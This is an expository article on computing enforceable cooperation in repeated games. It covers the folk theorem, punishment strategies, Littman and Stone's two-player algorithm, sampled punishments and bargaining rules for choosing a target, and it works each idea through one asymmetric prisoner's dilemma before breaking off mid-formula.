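# Computing fair and enforceable cooperation in repeated games

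## Repeated games, punishment and the folk theorem

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A repeated game models a lasting relationship in which the same players face the same decision round after round, and each can see what everyone did before. Two shops that set their prices every Monday play a repeated game, as do two countries that draw water from one river, or two trading programs that meet thousands of times a day. Repetition changes what players can achieve, because a player who cheats today has to deal with the same partner tomorrow. In *War and Peace*, his Nobel lecture in economics, Aumann (2005) described repetition as an enforcement mechanism that can replace binding contracts where no court exists to uphold them.

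The best-known result about these games is the folk theorem. Roughly, patient players can sustain any arrangement that gives each of them at least what they could get if the others did their worst, provided they threaten to punish whoever breaks it. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) explain in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that the name reflects the fact that game theorists knew the result well before anyone published it.

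To use the folk theorem, a person or program must compute which outcomes threats of punishment can sustain, choose one, and find a strategy that sustains it.

### A single round

The stage game is the game that the players play in every round. The example game has two players, Row and Column, who each choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) without seeing the other's choice. The table gives their payoffs, with Row's first. A pair of letters such as DC stands for a joint action, again with Row's action first.

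| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In a single round, Row gets 7 from D rather than 4 from C if Column plays C, and 1 rather than 0 if Column plays D. Column likewise gets 3 from D rather than 2 from C if Row plays C, and 1 rather than 0 if Row plays D. Each player therefore does better with D whatever the other does, so DD is the only equilibrium, even if players can choose at random. Its payoffs are (1, 1).

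Both players would prefer CC to DD, because it gives one player 4 instead of 1 and the other 2 instead of 1. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other possible outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off, so DD is not efficient. The example game is an asymmetric prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of two parties whose private incentives lead them to a result that both dislike.

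### Adding up an endless stream of payoffs

If the game goes on forever, each player receives an endless stream of payoffs, so comparing two strategies means comparing two streams. The simplest measure is the average payoff, a player's long-run mean per round. It suits fully patient players because no finite stretch of rounds affects it. For example, a player who loses 5 a round for a thousand rounds and then earns 4 a round forever has an average payoff of 4.

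Less patient players discount. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one. The discounted payoff of a stream u₀, u₁, u₂, … is

(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …),

where the factor 1 − δ rescales the sum so that a steady 4 per round is worth exactly 4. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, offer two readings of δ. Economists usually take it as a measure of impatience. It can also be the probability that the game continues for another round, which Burkov and Chaib-draa find more natural for machines: there is no obvious reason for a program to be impatient, but it can always break down.

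The two measures can differ even for simple arrangements. A schedule is a repeating sequence of joint actions. If the players alternate between CD and CC, the average payoffs are (2, 2.5) whichever comes first. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, Row values the schedule at about 2.11 if it opens with CC and about 1.89 if it opens with CD, because Row then has to wait for its payoff of 4.

The game also needs to have no known last round. Suppose both players knew that the game would end after round 1,000,000. Nobody can punish what happens in that round, so both play D. Cooperating in round 999,999 therefore has no effect on the last round, so both play D there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Repeated Games*, a set of Ohio State University lecture notes, uses this number and concludes that mutual defection in every round is the only equilibrium outcome for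 the prisoner's dilemma. With a constant chance of one more round, the argument fails because no round is known to be the last.

### Feasible and enforceable payoffs

Feasible payoffs are the average payoffs that some mixture of joint actions over time can produce. On a graph with Row's payoff on the horizontal axis and Column's on the vertical, the four joint actions are CD at (0, 3), CC at (4, 2), DC at (7, 0) and DD at (1, 1). The feasible set is the four-sided figure with those corners, including its edges and interior. For instance, playing CC half the time and DC half the time gives the payoffs midway along the edge between them. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's *Equilibria of Infinitely Repeated Games* requires the proportions to be ratios of whole numbers, so that a finite schedule can produce them exactly.

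Not every feasible point is one that both players would put up with. A player's security value, also known as its minimax value, is the payoff to which the other players can hold it when it answers them as well as possible. In symbols, player i's security value is

vᵢ = min over the others' actions of (max over i's own actions of i's payoff),

and the others may randomise. Suppose Column plays C with probability q. Row's best answer is D, which earns 7q + (1 − q) = 1 + 6q. Column can push this no lower than 1, by setting q to zero and always playing D. If Row plays C with probability p, Column's best answer is also D, worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, and again the minimum is 1. The list of security values is the disagreement point, or threat point. In the example game it is (1, 1), which happens to be what DD pays; in other games the disagreement point and the one-round equilibrium can lie far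 apart.

Munoz de Cote and Littman, in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, note that in two-player games a player can also guarantee itself its security value with a defensive strategy, whatever the opponent does. No rational player would therefore agree to less.

Enforceable payoffs are the feasible payoffs that give every player at least its security value. This condition removes the parts of the feasible region near CD, where Row gets less than 1, and near DC, where Column gets less than 1. The remaining region has four corners, at (1, 1), (1, 2.75), (4, 2) and (5.5, 1). Its efficient edge runs from (1, 2.75) through (4, 2) to (5.5, 1). Repeatedly playing CD three times and then CC once gives (1, 2.75). Alternating between CC and DC gives (5.5, 1).

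The edge bends at CC, where the tradeoff between the players' payoffs changes. To the left of CC, Column gains only a quarter of a point for each point Row gives up. To the right, Row gains one and a half points for each point Column gives up.

### The theorem and its proof

By the folk theorem, when players care about average payoffs, payoffs are enforceable exactly when some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game produces them. The proof here follows Jackson and colleagues' course slides.

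No equilibrium gives a player an average payoff below its security value. Suppose an equilibrium gave Row, whose security value is 1, an average of 0.8. Row could instead play, in each round, the best response to whatever Column's strategy prescribes for that round. By the definition of the security value, this earns Row at least 1 in every round, and hence at least 1 on average. Row would therefore gain by deviating alone, which contradicts the assumption that the strategies form an equilibrium.

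For the converse, pick any enforceable payoffs, say (4.75, 1.5), and build strategies that produce them.

1. Write the target as a mixture of joint actions. Here it is three quarters CC and one quarter DC.
2. Turn the fractions into a schedule, in this case CC, CC, CC, DC, and then the same four rounds again.
3. Let each player follow the schedule for as long as the other does.
4. If a player ever departs from it, let the other hold that player down to its security value forever. In the example game this means playing D.

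If both players follow the schedule, they average (4.75, 1.5). Column can deviate by playing D in a DC round, which gets it 1 instead of 0, or in a CC round, which gets it 3 instead of 2. Row's punishment then limits Column to at most 1 per round. One extra point has no effect on an average over infinitely many rounds, so Column's average falls from 1.5 to at most 1. Row can gain 3 extra points by deviating in a CC round, but its average then falls from 4.75 to at most 1. Neither player gains by deviating, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The argument doesn't depend on these particular numbers, and it extends to any number of players if all the others join in punishing a deviator.

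These strategies also need little memory. An agent has to remember its place in the schedule and whether anyone has deviated, which here takes four states for the schedule and one for the punishment. Burkov and Chaib-draa stress this because artificial agents have limited memory, and they describe strategies as finite automata, machines that move between a fixed number of states.

With discounting, whether a punishment deters deviation depends on how patient the players are. If the target is CC in every round and the punishment is DD forever, Row gets 7 once and 1 afterwards by deviating. Its discounted payoff is then 7(1 − δ) + δ, which is no better than a steady 4 exactly when δ is at least 1/2. Column compares 3(1 − δ) + δ with 2, and its threshold is also 1/2. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, show more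 generally that if a feasible target pays every player strictly more than its security value, sufficiently patient players can uphold it in a Nash equilibrium.

Each player's payoff must be strictly above its security value. At (5.5, 1), Column averages exactly its security value, and the alternating schedule breaks down under any discounting. When a DC round arrives, Column faces the stream 0, 2, 0, 2, …, which is worth 2δ/(1 + δ), less than 1 whenever δ < 1. Column does better to play D immediately and take 1 per round forever.

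### When punishing hurts the punisher

A threat deters only if the other player believes it, but a Nash equilibrium can depend on threats that no player would want to carry out. The usual remedy is to require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies remain a Nash equilibrium after every history, including those in which someone has deviated. No player can then gain by refusing to carry out a punishment.

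The example game passes this test because D is each player's best reply once both expect D forever. Fudenberg and Maskin credit the economist James Friedman with the general result that patient players can sustain, in a subgame perfect equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give everyone more than a one-round equilibrium does. They do this by reverting to that one-round equilibrium after a deviation.

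A game in Aumann's lecture shows why a threat to punish may not be credible. Rowena splits a sum either evenly, so that she and Colin get 10 each, or greedily, so that she gets 100 and he gets 1. At the same time, Colin either acquiesces or punishes, and if he punishes, both get nothing. He can threaten to punish forever if Rowena is ever greedy, and the threat deters her if her discount factor is at least 0.9. But if she is greedy anyway, carrying out the threat leaves Colin with nothing in every later round, when he could get 1 by acquiescing. Rowena therefore has reason to doubt that he would do it.

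The solution is to make punishment temporary. After a deviation, the other players keep the deviator's payoff low just long enough to wipe out its gain, and then everyone returns to the schedule. In the example game, Row gains 3 by deviating from CC, and each round of DD gives it 3 less than CC, so two rounds of punishment are more than enough for a patient Row. This works for players who care about average payoffs. Punishing lasts a finite number of rounds and doesn't change the punisher's long-run average, so the punisher gains nothing by refusing. A player who deviates repeatedly lowers its own average below the target. According to Aumann, he and Lloyd Shapley proved this "perfect" folk theorem in 1976, and Ariel Rubinstein proved it independently that year. Aumann and Shapley published their proof in *Long-Term Competition* (1994).

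Players who do notice a finite loss need a further incentive to punish. In Aumann's proof sketch, Rowena punishes Colin if he fails to punish her, and each later failure to punish is itself punished. He compares this to a speeding driver who does not offer a policeman a bribe for fear that the policeman will report it, while the policeman would not take one for fear that the driver will report him.

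With discounting, this sequence of punishments can fail. Fudenberg and Maskin construct a game in which the punisher loses 2 in every round of punishment while the deviator gets 0. Each threat must be harsher than the one it enforces, but distant rounds count for so little that lengthening a punishment eventually adds almost nothing to its severity. No discount factor below 1 is high enough to sustain every level of threat. For two players, they instead use a punishment phase in which each player plays the strategy that most limits what the other can earn. The phase lasts a set number of rounds before play returns to the schedule, and any deviation during the phase restarts it. Both players carry out the punishment because that is the quickest way back to the higher payoffs.

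For Rowena and Colin, with a discount factor of 0.95, a punishment phase of thirteen rounds is long enough. In each of these rounds, Rowena plays greedy, Colin punishes, and both get nothing. One greedy round followed by the phase is worth about 9.88 to Rowena, less than the 10 she gets by sharing. Colin also does better by carrying out the punishment. When the phase begins, completing it is worth about 5.13 to him, while acquiescing once, which gives him 1 but restarts the phase, is worth about 4.93.

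Groups of three or more can be harder to discipline than pairs. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which three players each pick one of two options and each receive 1 if all three choices match, and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so every payoff between 0 and 1 is enforceable. But with any discounting, no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4. Because all three always receive the same amount, the group can't punish one player or reward a punisher without doing the same to everyone. When the players' payoffs can vary independently, Fudenberg and Maskin recover the folk theorem by giving punishers a small bonus after the punishment ends.

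Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that players who can talk after a deviation may agree to skip even a subgame-perfect punishment if it hurts them both. They show that in many games this possibility narrows the range of cooperation that players can sustain. The example game has this problem because two rounds of DD hurt Column as well as Row, and both would rather return straight to CC. The players would be less likely to skip a punishment in which Row plays C for one round while Column plays D. Column would receive 3 and so would not want to cancel it, and a Row with a discount factor of at least 0.75 would still not gain from the original deviation.

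### Too many equilibria

The problem with the folk theorem is that it allows so many equilibria. CC in every round is an equilibrium outcome of the repeated example game, but so are DD in every round and every enforceable point in between. Munoz de Cote and Littman call the result a "daunting set" of equilibria to choose from, and the Ohio State notes raise the question of whether game theory has lost all its predictive power.

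For an agent that has to act, choosing which equilibrium to aim for is harder than computing one, at least with two players. Littman and Stone turned the theorem into a polynomial-time algorithm for the two-player case. Efficiency narrows the choice to the bent edge from (1, 2.75) to (5.5, 1), but that edge still holds infinitely many points, and any move along it that helps Row hurts Column. Binmore (2006) argues that human fairness norms evolved to solve this problem by selecting one of the infinitely many efficient equilibria in the repeated game of life that our prehuman ancestors played. A program has no such norms unless someone supplies a rule, such as maximizing the smallest gain over the disagreement point. Without a rule, Row would aim for (5.5, 1) and Column for (1, 2.75), and the folk theorem gives neither player a reason to accept a different point.

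## Littman and Stone's algorithm for two players

*A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) gives an algorithm for finding an arrangement that two fully patient players can enforce with threats. An earlier version was presented at a 2003 conference on electronic commerce. The algorithm takes the payoffs of the stage game as input, solves two small optimisation problems and then searches the payoff table. It returns a strategy for each player, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game under average payoffs.

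### Working out the threats

The algorithm needs to know the worst that each player can do to the other. To find the worst that Column can do to Row, it ignores Column's own payoffs and treats the game as zero-sum, which means that Column gains whatever Row loses. Column then looks for the mix of actions that makes Row's best reply as poor as possible. If Column plays C with probability q in the example game, the problem is to make v as small as possible subject to

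4q + 0(1 − q) ≤ v (Row replies with C)

7q + 1(1 − q) ≤ v (Row replies with D)

0 ≤ q ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, because the unknowns q and v never multiply each other, and standard software solves such problems quickly even when they have thousands of unknowns. Here the solution is v = 1, which is Row's security value, and q = 0, which means that Column's attack strategy is to play D every time. A second linear program with the roles reversed gives Column's security value, also 1, and Row's attack strategy, also D. Solving the two zero-sum games also yields each player's defensive strategy, as Munoz de Cote and Littman explain.

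This can be harder than in the example game, where the best attack is a single action. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match and loses 1 to Column if they differ. If Column always shows heads, Row can do the same and win 1 every round. Column can hold Row to 0 on average only by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability. In larger games, the right probabilities are rarely so obvious.

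### Finding a target

Once a program has the security values, it needs little more work to find an enforceable result. Vincent Conitzer points out in his Duke University slides, *Repeated Games*, that both players can play their defensive strategies. Each then gets at least its security value, so the result is always enforceable. In the example game, this gives DD forever, which is a valid equilibrium but involves no cooperation. Conitzer calls Littman and Stone's equilibrium "nicer".

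To do better, the program must search for a mixture of joint actions that benefits both players. With two players this search is short, because the efficient edge of the feasible set consists of straight segments with a joint action at each end, so an efficient target never needs more than two joint actions. The program can check every joint action and every pair, then keep the best mixture by the designer's chosen rule.

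Suppose both players should gain equally, which is one of several rules that the next section compares. If the players spend a fraction t of the rounds on CC and the rest on CD, Row averages 4t and Column averages 3 − t. Since both have a security value of 1, their gains are equal when 4t = 3 − t, or t = 3/5. The target is therefore (2.4, 2.4), which the players reach by repeating three rounds of CC followed by two of CD.

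Burkov and Chaib-draa say that Littman and Stone's algorithm works for any two-player repeated game, including games, such as zero-sum ones, where no mixture gives both players more than their security values. Threats have no such mixture to enforce in these games, but the players don't need them, because a one-round equilibrium is easy to find. Both players start with their defensive strategies. If neither can do better by switching, this is an equilibrium. If Row can do better, it switches to its best reply and gets more than its security value, while Column's defensive strategy still guarantees Column at least its own.

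Column then has no profitable switch of its own. If it had one, it could switch in a small fraction of the rounds. Column would gain a little and Row would still be above its security value, so the game would offer a mutual gain, which it doesn't. The players can therefore repeat this one-round equilibrium forever.

The step in which one player switches to its best reply matters. Munoz de Cote and Littman's later algorithm has both players play defensively whenever it finds no mutual gain, which is enough in a zero-sum game but not in every game of this kind. For example, consider a game in which Column always gets 0. Row always gets 1 from its first action, and gets 5 or 0 from its second, depending on Column's choice. Row's defensive strategy is the first action. But Column has no preference and may well be making the choice that gives Row 5 for its second action, in which case Row would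 do better by switching.

### Counters and states

A target becomes a strategy when each player knows what to do after every possible history. Littman and Stone use finite-state strategies, which need only a limited memory of what has happened. For the target (2.4, 2.4), each player can keep two counters, one for its place in the five-round schedule and one for the punishment rounds still to come. The strategies then follow four rules:

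1. If no punishment phase is under way, play the scheduled action.
2. If both players did so, move on to the next place in the schedule, and return to the first place after the fifth.
3. If one player deviated, stay at the same place and start a punishment phase whose length depends on who deviated.
4. During the phase, play the attack strategy against the deviator, who makes its best reply. Afterwards, resume the schedule at the interrupted round.

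In the example game, both players play D throughout a punishment phase. Their actions during the phase do not affect how long it lasts.

Counters allow a strategy with millions of states to have a short description. Five rounds are easy to list one by one, but if CC paid Row 4.000001 instead of 4, the players would need 1,000,000 rounds of CC in every 1,666,667 to gain equally. Each further decimal place in the payoff can make the schedule about ten times longer, so an algorithm that wrote out a separate state for every round would soon take far too long to print its answer. A counter that can reach 1,666,667 needs only 21 binary digits, and another decimal place adds three or four more.

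### How long to punish

A punishment phase has to be long enough to cancel whatever the deviator gained. Suppose Row deviates in a CC round. It gets 7 for playing D against C, followed by k punishment rounds that pay it at most 1 each. The schedule then resumes at the interrupted round, so the deviation has inserted k + 1 extra rounds into the game and changed nothing else. Those extra rounds average

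(7 + k)/(k + 1),

and Row gains nothing from them if this is at most 2.4. Three punishment rounds give 10/4 = 2.5, which is slightly too much. Four give 11/5 = 2.2, so k is 4.

A phase of three rounds instead of four would not deter Row from deviating. Row could deviate each time the schedule resumed and collect 7, 1, 1, 1 over and over. It would average 2.5, a little more than it gets by cooperating, and Column would average 0.75, less than if it had never tried to cooperate.

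Column is easier to deter. By playing D in a CC round, it gets 3 instead of 2, and one punishment round brings its average over the extra rounds down to (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Neither player has a reason to deviate from CD, because Row would get 1 in that round and Column would get 2, both below 2.4 even before any punishment.

For a player whose best deviation pays m, whose target payoff is t and whose security value is v, the same calculation gives

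k ≥ (m − t)/(t − v).

The denominator is the player's gain, so a smaller gain requires a longer punishment. A target that paid Row 1.01 would require 599 rounds of punishment. If it paid exactly 1, no finite punishment would deter Row from taking the 7, so the algorithm looks for a target that gives both players a strict gain.

The length of punishment needed also depends on where the schedule resumes. In Burkov and Chaib-draa's description, the players return to the beginning of the schedule after a punishment. Row could exploit this by cooperating in the first two CC rounds and deviating in the third, so that play never reached the two CD rounds in which Row gets nothing. With a five-round punishment, Row would receive 4, 4, 7 and then five 1s, an average of 2.5. Column would need a six-round punishment to deter this. Resuming at the interrupted round prevents a deviator from skipping the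 rounds it likes least.

### Why repetition makes the computation easier

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. Solving linear programs and searching for a target both take polynomial time. With 20 actions per player, there are 400 joint actions and 79,800 pairs of them, and each pair requires solving only a simple equation. Counters keep the strategies short, so writing them down also takes polynomial time.

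*Polytime Algorithms for One-to-Many Matching Games* (2021) gives an explicit bound for a related task, finding an equilibrium of a two-player repeated game when each player also has an outside option. If the players have a and b actions, and the stage game takes L bits to write down, the algorithm takes at most on the order of (ab)^2.5 × L steps. Giving both players ten times as many actions multiplies the first factor by 100,000, which is a steep increase but far slower than exponential growth.

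No polynomial-time method is known for the one-round game. Its difficulty was a well-known open problem when Littman and Stone wrote. Andersen and Conitzer (2013) report in *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games* that later work showed the problem is PPAD-complete even for two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which no fast general method is known. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would also solve all the others in the class quickly.

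A game repeated forever is easier to analyse than the same game played once. In a one-round equilibrium, each player's mix of actions has to be a best reply to the other's, so a program can't compute either mix separately. It could guess which actions each player uses and then solve for the probabilities, but with 20 actions each there are about a trillion possible guesses. In the repeated game, the threat of punishment gives the players their reason to cooperate, so the scheduled actions don't have to be best replies in their own round, and in the example game they usually aren't. The program can therefore compute each threat separately and then choose the schedule.

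### Punishing with random samples

Even polynomial time can be too long for a large enough game. Andersen and Conitzer mention hide-and-seek games and security games on networks, where researchers have found the harshest punishment hard to compute. They argue that an agent seldom needs the harshest punishment, and they compare using it every time to imposing the death penalty for jaywalking. A punishment only has to make a player regret deviating.

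Their algorithm replaces the linear programs with random samples of r actions:

1. For each player, every other player draws r of its own actions at random and threatens to choose among them with equal probability.
2. The algorithm computes the most that the player could earn against this threat. This is the player's punishment value.
3. It goes through the joint actions one at a time, beginning with those it has not yet looked at, until it finds one that pays every player at least its punishment value.
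4. It returns that joint action together with the threats, or reports failure if there is none.

Any pair of strategies the algorithm returns is a Nash equilibrium for fully patient players, because the other player punishes any deviation forever, so the deviator averages no more than they would have earned by cooperating.

In the example game, let r be 2, so that each player punishes by tossing a coin to choose between C and D. Each player's best reply to the coin is D, which averages 4 for Row and 2 for Column. The punishment values are therefore (4, 2), the same as the payoffs from CC. Although tossing a coin is a much weaker threat than always playing D, it is just strong enough to enforce CC, so the algorithm returns CC.

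If r is 1, the algorithm succeeds only when both players draw D as their threat, which has a probability of 1/4. It then returns CC, which it checks first because computing the punishment values has already used the other three joint actions. In larger games it also stops at the first joint action that meets the punishment values, so it doesn't favour efficient or fair outcomes. It can't find (2.4, 2.4) because it considers only single joint actions.

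The method works best when payoffs have no pattern. Andersen and Conitzer analyse games in which every payoff is an independent random number between 0 and 1. If a player punishes by mixing enough randomly chosen actions, each of its opponent's replies earns close to 1/2 on average, and so does the best reply. About a quarter of all joint actions in a two-player game pay both players more than 1/2, so a search soon finds one. Their theorem makes this precise for m players with n actions each. Suppose the algorithm checks x joint actions that it did not use to compute the punishment values, and that

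√(ln(mn/ε) / (2rᵐ⁻¹)) + (1 − ε^(1/x))^(1/m) ≤ 1/2.

Then it succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2ε and reads at most mnrᵐ⁻¹ + xm payoffs. The first term allows for punishment values above 1/2, and the second for bad luck in the search.

With 1,000 actions for each of the two players and a 99% chance of success, samples of 31 actions and a search of about 2,750 joint actions satisfy the formula. The algorithm then needs roughly 67,500 of the game's two million payoffs, or 3.4%, and this share falls as games get larger.

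Real games do have patterns, so Andersen and Conitzer also ran experiments with GAMUT, a program that generates games of many standard types. They improved the algorithm by having it draw new threats from time to time and keep the best one found for each player. Because the algorithm can fail, they counted its running time as if the linear programming method ran alongside it and both stopped when either found an answer. The total could therefore never be more than twice the time of linear programming alone.

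With two players, sampling was faster on eight families of games, including the random games, the traveller's dilemma, minimum-effort games and wars of attrition. It was slower on ten, including majority voting, guessing two-thirds of the average, and the Bertrand and Cournot models of competing firms. Andersen and Conitzer conclude that agents in complex, messy interactions generally don't need a complete model of the game or an optimal punishment. The experiments only partly support this, since sampling was slower on both models of competing firms.

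Zero-sum games are the hardest for the algorithm. In such a game the players' security values add up to zero, and so do their payoffs in every joint action. If a sampled threat is even slightly weaker than the best one, the punishment values add up to more than zero, and no joint action can satisfy both players. The algorithm can fail even with the best threats. In matching pennies with r = 2, the coin toss is the best punishment and both punishment values are 0, but every joint action gives one player 1 and the other −1. Alternating between a match and a mismatch would work, but the algorithm doesn't search for mixtures. Andersen and Conitzer note that several of the families on which it lost are zero-sum or nearly so.

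With three players, sampling has the further advantage that its threats never require the punishers to coordinate their random choices. Finding the harshest punishment that two players can inflict on a third is NP-hard if the punishers randomise independently, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Linear programming avoids this problem by letting the punishers coordinate, which requires a shared signal that the third player can't see. In Andersen and Conitzer's three-player experiments, the methods' relative speeds were much the same as with two players. More than 80% of the equilibria from the combined method worked without coordinated punishment, against about 40% for linear programming alone.

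Random three-player games also need smaller samples, because two punishers who each mix seven actions produce 49 equally likely combinations. With 100 actions per player, the theorem gives a 99% chance of success from about 18,000 of the three million payoffs. This is consistent with the three-player hardness results in a later section, which concern methods that must work for every game.

### Wrong payoffs, misread actions and weak threats

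Littman and Stone's algorithm assumes the payoff table is correct, and small errors in it can break the equilibrium. If Row received 10 from DC instead of 7, a four-round punishment would leave it with an average of 14/5 = 2.8 over the extra rounds. Row would profit from deviating every time, and Column would need a six-round punishment to stop it. Sampling reduces the number of payoffs an agent has to know, but those payoffs must still be accurate.

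The strategies also rely on each player seeing the other's actions correctly. Suppose that in the first round of the (2.4, 2.4) schedule, Row plays C but Column misreads it as D. Column begins a four-round punishment. Row, unaware of the mistake, takes Column's D for a deviation and punishes in turn. When Column returns to the schedule in round 6, it is one place behind Row. In round 8 Column plays C where Row expects D, so Row punishes, and Column takes that for a new deviation. The same thing happens in round 15, so a single misread action keeps the players punishing each other even though neither meant to deviate. In their 2013 survey, Burkov and Chaib-draa knew of no results on finite-state strategies for games in which players observe actions imperfectly.

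Random punishments are hard to check even when players see every action. If Column is supposed to choose between two actions by tossing a coin, it can secretly favour the one it prefers, and Row can be certain of a breach only if Column plays some other action. Fully patient players have no reason to cheat, because a finite punishment phase doesn't affect their long-run averages. A later section deals with players who discount the future, who do have a reason to cheat.

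Full patience also makes Littman and Stone's threats credible. Burkov and Chaib-draa describe the equilibrium as subgame-perfect, as do Conitzer's slides. Andersen and Conitzer guarantee only a Nash equilibrium, and their punishments last forever. In the example game, if Column tosses a coin while Row plays D, Column averages 0.5, but it could get 1 by always playing D, so it would rather not carry out the threat as stated. A temporary punishment would solve this for patient players if the target gave each of them strictly more than its punishment value. But CC gives Row exactly 4, the same as Row earns against the coin, so no finite number of coin tosses would cancel the 3 points Row gained by deviating.

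## Five rules for choosing a target, compared in one game

Choosing a target is a bargaining problem, which consists of a set of possible agreements and the payoffs the players get if they fail to agree. In the example game, the possible agreements are the enforceable payoffs, and the players get the disagreement point, (1, 1), if they can't settle on one.

A bargaining rule is a formula that picks one agreement from any such problem. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that a rule can be used to predict what negotiators will settle on or to advise them, as an arbitrator would. An agent choosing a target needs some of each, because it wants an arrangement that is fair and that its partner will go along with.

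The table shows what five rules give in the example game. The self-serving rule has two rows because its target depends on who is choosing.

| Rule | What it maximises | Target | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | The smaller gain | (2.4, 2.4) | CC 3 times, CD twice |
| Nash | The product of the gains | (4, 2) | CC every time |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The smaller gain, as a share of each player's largest possible gain | (3.74, 2.07) | CC 43 times, CD 3 times |
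| Utilitarian | The total payoff | (5.5, 1) | CC once, DC once |
| Self-serving (Row) | Row's payoff | (5.5, 1) | CC once, DC once |
| Self-serving (Column) | Column's payoff | (1, 2.75) | CD 3 times, CC once |

### Equal gains

Write x and y for Row's and Column's payoffs, and v₁ and v₂ for their security values. The egalitarian rule maximises

min(x − v₁, y − v₂).

At (2.4, 2.4) both players gain 1.4, and every other point on the efficient edge leaves one of them with less. Munoz de Cote and Littman call this the fairest of the efficient solutions. The formula allows unequal gains when equalizing them would be wasteful. If Row could gain at most 2, and Column gained 5 from Row's best arrangement, the rule would select that arrangement rather than reduce Column's gain to 2.

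The egalitarian rule belongs to a family in which the players' gains keep a fixed ratio. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) introduced this family. The rule's best defence is strong monotonicity, which means that if new agreements become possible and the old ones remain, neither player gets less. A player therefore has no reason to hide an opportunity from its partner. Kıbrıs proves that only the egalitarian rule combines this property with three milder ones: no other agreement may be better for both players, symmetric problems must have symmetric solutions, and adding a constant to one player's payoffs must not change the arrangement.

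*Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility* (Myerson, 1977) derives equal gains from a different set of four conditions, including one on sequences of bargaining problems, which arise when players bargain in stages. Suppose Row and Column first agree on a stopgap worth (2, 2) and later bargain again with the stopgap as their fallback. The egalitarian rule still leads to (2.4, 2.4), but the Nash rule leads to (3, 2.25) instead of the (4, 2) it picks when the players bargain only once.

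The main objection to the egalitarian rule is that equalizing payoffs can take much more from one player than it gives the other. Compared with CC in every round, the egalitarian schedule gives Row 1.6 less per round and Column only 0.4 more. The rule also assumes that a point for Row is worth the same as a point for Column.

### The largest product

The Nash rule maximises

(x − v₁)(y − v₂).

CC gives a product of 3 × 1 = 3, against 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 for the egalitarian target. The mathematician John Nash worked out the rule as an undergraduate, for an elective course in international economics, before he knew that game theory existed, as Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) recount in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, showed that it is the only rule with four properties:

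- **Efficiency.** No other agreement is better for both players.
- **Symmetry.** If the players' positions are interchangeable, they get equal gains.
- **Scale invariance.** Measuring a player's payoffs in different units, or from a different zero, doesn't change the arrangement.
- **Contraction independence.** If the players would choose an agreement from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.

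The example game illustrates the proof. Subtracting 1 from each player's payoff and then dividing Row's by 3 moves CC to (1, 1) and the other corners of the enforceable set to (0, 0), (0, 1.75) and (1.5, 0). This rescaled set lies inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The triangle is symmetric, so its solution is (1, 1) by symmetry and efficiency. The rescaled set also contains (1, 1), so by contraction independence (1, 1) is its solution too. By scale invariance, the solution in the original units is CC.

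Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, found that the result still holds if the efficiency axiom is replaced with the requirement that both players gain from agreeing.

The rule can also be justified by how people bargain. *Nash Bargaining Solution*, a 2025 course note, presents a characterisation by Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson based on threats and counter-threats. A player who dislikes a proposed agreement can demand a better one and accept some risk that the talks fail. The Nash solution is the agreement at which the other player can always respond to such a demand by insisting on the original proposal at the same risk.

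At (2.4, 2.4), for instance, Row can demand CC. That would raise its gain from 1.4 to 3, so Row will accept up to a 53% risk of collapse. Column would gain 1.4 by holding out successfully and 1 by giving in, so it will accept a risk of only up to 29%. If the risk is 40%, Row will press its demand and Column should yield. If the players are at CC, Column's demand for (2.4, 2.4) fails, because Column will accept a risk of at most 29%, while Row will accept up to 53% to keep CC.

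Bargaining models that make no appeal to fairness can also lead to the Nash solution. Kıbrıs describes one in which two players take turns proposing how to divide something until one accepts the other's offer. As the players become more patient, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution.

This connection to bargaining strength is also a reason to doubt that the rule is fair. In Kıbrıs's main example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff t between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants to be high. If the payoffs are 1 − t for the Union and t for the candidate, the Nash rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If the candidate is more risk-averse, with a payoff of √t, the tariff falls to 1/3. An arbitrator might not consider greater risk aversion a good reason to give the candidate a worse outcome.

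### Equal shares of the best hope

The most disputed of Nash's axioms is contraction independence. In a different problem, disagreement gives both players 0, each could get at most 100, and the best compromise is (75, 75). The players then discover an option worth (100, 70). For any given payoff to Row, Column can now get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution moves from (75, 75) to (100, 70), so Column loses 5.

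Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replace contraction independence with a condition that rules this out. If the set of agreements grows without changing the most that one player could hope for, the other player must not lose. Together with Nash's other three axioms, this leaves only one rule, which maximises

min((x − v₁)/(a₁ − v₁), (y − v₂)/(a₂ − v₂)).

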